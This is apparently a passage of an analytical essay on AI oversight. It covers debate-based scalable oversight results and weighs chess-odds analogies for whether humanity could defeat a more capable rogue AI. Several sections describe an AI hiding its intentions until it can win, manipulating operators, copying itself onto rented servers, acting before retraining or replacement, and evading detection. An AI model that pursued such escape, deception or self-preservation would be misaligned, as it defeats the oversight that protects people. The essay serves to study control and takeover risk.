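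At a success rate of 99% per round, the half-life is 69 rounds, and at 99.9% it is 693. For small failure rates, halving the rate doubles the half-life. The estimated success rate of 51.7% in Debate gives a half-life of about one round. In the other three games the half-life is about a third of a round, so control would probably be lost at the first attempt.

The half-life can't be interpreted until someone specifies whether a round is a day, a task or a new generation of models. The formula also treats p as constant. If the overseen system improves faster than its overseer, p falls from round to round, and the true half-life is shorter than the one calculated from the first round's p.

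### General ability and skill at overseeing

The study's models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the four games with newer ones. Several papers from 2026 are relevant, though, to the curves' underlying assumption that a model's general ability largely determines how good an overseer it is.

The most direct test uses debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model propose an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge sees only the proposer's case. The last column shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

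| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

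The first two rows have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but the critic helped a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when two conditions held: it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Where debate helped, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

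Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they can't fully separate their two conditions from broader ability. They also used only problems with answers that a computer could check. Still, the result suggests a concrete way to increase a Guard's head start. A critic gives the weaker side an extra resource, as an extra rook does in odds chess, but it helps only if that side knows how to use it.

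In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two stronger models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. On the curves, the new format raises the low end of the Guard's line and flattens its slope, so it would help a very weak overseer but become a disadvantage as the overseer improved. The comparison comes from one pair of stronger models, and a second pair showed no significant variation in judge ability.

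Judges may also differ in ways that no rating of general ability captures. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people benefited from debate but weaker models didn't. If that holds up, curves fitted to AI judges are a poor guide to human overseers. According to the paper, some of its judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, which may explain part of its mixed results for AI. Its debaters also argued for assigned statements, so the results describe typical arguments and don't show how judges would cope with the most misleading ones. The same caution applies to the flat debaters' line in the 2025 study.

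The strongest challenge comes from *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), which tested whether nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, could tell from records of an assistant's replies whether it had revealed another customer's data. In the clearest cases, a 20-line program scored 100%. The models scored 30 to 49 percentage points lower, and the more capable ones were not noticeably better, though a sample of nine could easily miss a moderate relationship between capability and accuracy. A lack of general ability is still a hard way to explain why all nine did badly at such a simple check.

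*Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on deception in negotiations between stronger and weaker models, discusses the Guard and Houdini model as related work that helps explain how the size of a mismatch affects the failure of oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production, so the estimates cannot be compared with a record of real successes and failures.

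## From the chessboard to a contest with a more capable AI

In Robert Miles's analogy, humanity is an amateur facing a grandmaster, and the details don't matter because, as titotal quotes him, "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on AI risk, similarly notes that an ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* uses Magnus Carlsen as its example, but adds that the argument matters only if there is a large and complex range of strategies to search, as it says there is in the real world.

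Miles has been more careful in interviews. On Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), he said he was guaranteed to lose to DeepMind's AlphaGo, but only at Go. Anyone can still unplug AlphaGo, and it can't consider that possibility because unplugging isn't a Go move. An AI that reasons about the whole world would plan for a shutdown as it would for any other move. In Miles's view, the danger therefore starts with generality, and greater capability then makes people more likely to lose.

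He also did not claim that people could never control a superintelligent AI. He said on a machine ethics podcast (Byford and Miles (2021), in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*) that a plan to contain or outwit one is "not guaranteed to fail", but is too far from guaranteed to succeed when the stakes are so high. He would rather build an AI that shares people's goals. titotal's games don't conflict with this view, since a plan that works nine times out of ten would still be far less reliable than Miles wants.

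titotal was answering the stronger claim that the details can't matter. If people discover a rogue AI early, he argued, it may be far more intelligent than they are, but they will have far more resources. The world's militaries could combine against it while it still relied on people for electricity and servers. He added that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a much more intelligent one that had escaped control. His argument needs five premises, and chess doesn't support them all equally well.

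| What the argument needs | What chess guarantees |
|---|---|
| Some lead in resources beats any level of skill | A player with only a king can't give checkmate |
| The side with the lead is competent enough to use it | Nothing, since a beginner can lose with an extra queen |
| The opponent can't capture, outgrow or secretly match the lead | Captured pieces leave the board, only pawns can become stronger pieces, and both players see everything |
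| The weaker side knows that a contest has begun | Both players agree to a game |
| Both sides know the rules and the possible moves | The rules are fixed, and either player can list every legal move |

### Whether some lead beats any skill

Extra skill stops mattering when a game is simple enough. One LessWrong commenter noted that a person can draw against any AI at tic-tac-toe. He expected the opposite in the physical world, which has far more possible states and actions than chess. Another commenter thought that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive in the physical world.

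But a larger world also contains more that nobody can predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. A third commenter argued that someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still have trouble predicting the weather a year ahead any better, so greater intelligence might not decide a single struggle for power. One reply to this kind of argument, in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that an agent able to influence a chaotic system even slightly could, in principle, steer it instead of just predicting it. That would take extremely precise measurements, though, and the instruments and access needed to make them are also resources.

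The premise is very likely true in the extreme case. If an AI runs on one computer and cannot affect anything outside it, people can switch it off however intelligent it is. Other cases are less clear. titotal wrote that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 km/h. Readers replied that the AI might be the one launching the missile, or might have found a way to scramble its guidance.

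### Whether people could use their lead

titotal said himself that a player needs to understand the game to use extra material. The question is whether humanity would be more like the adult who beat Stockfish or the child who lost to his father with an extra queen. One critic chose the child. He compared people to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules.

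*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives some reason to take this comparison seriously. In competitive games such as Dota 2, an online team game, serious competitors are far better than everyone else because competition forces them to get rid of their mistakes. Armies and security services have had that kind of practice against other people, but very little against anything more capable.

In computer strategy games, the side with more resources can still lose if it plays badly. As one of titotal's readers pointed out, the built-in opponents often get enormous extra resources at the highest difficulty settings, and people still beat them reliably.

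Many people working together don't automatically make a better player either. In his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Miles imagines a company trying to win at StarCraft, a real-time strategy game. It can hire the best players in the world, but it can't play much better than they do. Humanity might also fail to act together. One commenter asked what was stopping someone from firing a missile at GPT-4's servers, and thought it unlikely that many people would ever coordinate against an AI.

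A controllable AI is an important part of titotal's reply because it could supply the skill that people lack, but people would have to know that it was helping them. One proposal for studying this problem gives each chess player a randomly chosen AI adviser, set up either to help the player win or secretly to make the player lose. Players who can't tell which kind they have might do better to ignore the advice. If the controllable AI is more capable than its users, they face the problem of overseeing a stronger system before the contest with the rogue AI begins.

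### How a lead can disappear

In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players can put the pieces they capture back on the board as their own. A real conflict is closer to shogi than to chess in this respect. If 90 units face 10 and 40 of the 90 are destroyed, the larger side still leads by 50 to 10. If those 40 change sides instead, each side has 50.

titotal listed defection and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent party. One of his critics objected to treating humanity as a single player at all, because an AI would face a collection of separate people it could exploit. He also thought it mattered little who legally owned a resource. Miles made a similar point about an AI that can only exchange text with its operator. The operator is then the main obstacle between the AI and whatever it wants, and people are easier to manipulate than a well-built computer system.

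In the AI box game, one person plays an AI and uses only text to try to persuade another person to release it. A reviewer of titotal's post found accounts of this game more valuable than the chess experiment, because they suggest that a more intelligent player can win with almost no resources. But both players are human, so the game can't test how much a large gap in intelligence would matter.

A lead can also shrink because the other side grows. An AI might earn money, copy itself onto rented computers or develop new technology. Suppose its resources double every month while people's stay the same (the rate is invented). A lead of 1,000 to 1 then lasts about ten months, and a lead of a million to 1 lasts about twenty. The general formula is

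time until the sides are level = doubling time × log2(lead)

so a lead a thousand times larger buys only ten more months. An AI that depended on human-run servers and power stations would find it hard to grow like this once people had noticed it. For that reason, titotal's argument relies heavily on early discovery.

### Whether people would know in time

One reader thought titotal's argument failed at the words "if a rogue AI is caught early on". He wrote that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that no superintelligence would let people find out about a fight before it had guaranteed its own victory. A LessWrong commenter listed what a clever side with few resources would do instead of fighting: cooperate, make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret. An AI that openly went to war from a weak position would make a mistake that even a person in its place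 could avoid.

Miles described the same incentive using a robot whose only goal is to make tea. The robot behaves well while its owner can switch it off and does as it likes once the owner no longer can. If a rogue AI behaved this way, people would have to fight it with whatever lead they still had when it chose to act, which might be much smaller than the lead they have now.

But waiting is also risky for the AI. Miles argues that a system with goals will try to prevent changes to them. Developers regularly retrain and replace their models, so an AI that expects this may have to act before it is ready. Suppose it has a 10% chance each month of getting caught or replaced. It then has about a 35% chance of lasting the ten months it needs to overcome a lead of 1,000 to 1, and a 12% chance of lasting the twenty months it needs at a million to 1. The larger lead helps because it gives people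 more time to catch or replace the AI.

The 10% monthly figure is also invented, and critics would expect a more intelligent AI to lower it. At 1% a month, the AI would have an 82% chance of lasting the full twenty months. People's chances may therefore depend more on how well they can detect a hostile AI than on the size of their lead.

The first AI to try this might also be bad at it. When LessWrong's moderators featured titotal's post, they noted that people with some advantage might still defeat a less developed AI, even if a vastly superhuman one could win from an extreme disadvantage. It is also much more plausible that people would discover a less developed AI's attempt early.

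### Rules and moves nobody has listed

Several commenters observed that Stockfish can't edit the position or punch its opponent. In a real conflict, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. A brilliant general may lose to a mediocre one who has far more troops and the same kinds of weapons, but could win by developing the first nuclear bomb. It is hard to say how much this matters for AI, because people can't give examples of moves that no person could think of.

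Stockfish also has to wait for its opponent to move, whereas a fast AI in the real world might act a thousand times before people responded once. In odds chess, the break-even point rises by hundreds of rating points when people have only seconds to think, even though the players still take turns.

Looser rules don't always help the stronger side, though. One commenter always lost at arm-wrestling to much stronger people but had beaten some of them in real fights, where surprise and leverage also counted. He admitted that a trained fighter would learn from the first defeat and that the same trick probably wouldn't work twice.

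People can also change the rules. One commenter thought an inhuman opponent could easily bring down existing institutions, and gave the example of Operation Bernhard, a German plan in the Second World War to forge British banknotes. Someone replied that the government could have introduced a more secure note and used tax and bank records to undo the damage. Like the rest of titotal's argument, this defence depends on noticing the attack early enough to respond.

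### What chess takes away from the weaker side

Chess also denies the weaker player some important advantages that people can have over an AI. People who lose to Stockfish can close the program. Before an AI runs, its developers choose its hardware, its internet access and which actions need human approval. They can also require it to explain every plan in advance, which a chess player who receives queen odds can't demand of an opponent.

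Miles is right that a general AI may anticipate these measures, but it may still be unable to counter them. In a lost position, Stockfish can calculate that checkmate is coming and still have no move that prevents it.

People's advantage in resources might also be far larger than any normal chess handicap. titotal expected people to need much more than the 30% extra material of queen odds, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. But he thought the real imbalance could be "ridiculously high" if people caught the AI early. One data centre against the world's armed forces is closer to a bare king against a full set than to queen odds, and the result from that position is too obvious for anyone to play matches from it.

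The weaker side may not need to win, either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position that a beginner can see is a draw, but that Stockfish evaluates as winning for the side with extra pieces. The post concludes that an AI could have obvious weaknesses and still win a fight for control, just as Stockfish beats everyone at chess despite this one.

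That is a fair warning against relying on an AI's blind spots. But people with an extra rook have drawn against Leela by blocking the board, and a draw could be enough outside chess too. If people can keep an AI contained, they don't have to defeat it, as long as it isn't using the time to grow stronger.

### Why chess gives no exchange rate

Even if all five premises held, chess couldn't show how large a lead people would need. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* tries to calculate the lead needed in chess. It estimates a rating of about 3500 for DeepMind's AlphaZero and a value of about 200 rating points for a pawn. Without its queen, AlphaZero should therefore play at about 1500 and lose reliably to a grandmaster rated 2500.

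Engines of similar strength give very different results when they play without a queen. The estimated break-even rating ranges from about 720 for Stockfish to about 2850 for Leela in one-minute games, depending on the engine, the opponent and the time control. The grandmaster would be a clear underdog against Leela at that speed but a clear favourite in ten-minute games.

Outside chess, resources such as soldiers, computers and money have no standard piece values, and their worth depends on what the opponent can do to them. No rating measures general success in the world for both people and AI systems, either. Producing one would take many contests between many players, and a struggle for control might happen only once. titotal acknowledged that his games provide very little evidence about what would count as an extra queen in a fight with a real AI.

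### What a better test would need

Several people who doubted the chess result still wanted more experiments of this kind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had long wanted someone to run them. He considered chess one of the least interesting games to use, suggested Go or StarCraft instead, and thought a proper study would at least have to retrain the engines for the handicap.

Go allows much finer handicaps than chess. Gwern Branwen pointed out that removing a chess piece makes a large difference and changes the character of the game, while Go players can adjust the handicap one stone at a time. One commenter found that KataGo, running on ordinary hardware, could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game.

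KataGo's training is also a useful model. In games where one side can search more than the other, the same neural network plays both sides. If the stronger side discovers a trick that works too well, the weaker side also learns it and starts avoiding it. KataGo's main developer said this encourages general strategies for using extra computing power rather than tricks against a particular opponent. A test based on such training would be a better measure of general skill than one in which only the stronger side has prepared. But Go, like chess, has no hidden information and no economy to build.

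StarCraft has both, as players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, gather resources throughout the game and act at the same time. Researchers could vary one side's starting resources, income or speed and look for the break-even point of each. They already know how to control speed, since DeepMind's AI player AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 with limits on how fast it could act.

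Neither game has much room for betrayal. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and often break their promises, would be better for testing whether an AI can overcome a weak starting position by negotiating. Meta's AI Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022, but it started with normal forces, so its results don't show how much negotiation can make up for starting with fewer.

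In all these games, the players know they are in a contest. A test closer to a conflict with a more capable AI would let one side decide when to start it, while the other had to work out whether it had an enemy. Both sides would need to train against each other with the handicap until neither was improving much. Researchers would then need to repeat the games at several skill levels.

The reviewer who preferred the AI box game suggested studying AI control instead, where researchers test whether safeguards still work when a model tries to get around them. These experiments lack the clean rules of a board game, but they can measure the defender's advantage in terms of resources a developer can provide, such as hours of human review or the share of an AI's actions that a weaker model checks.
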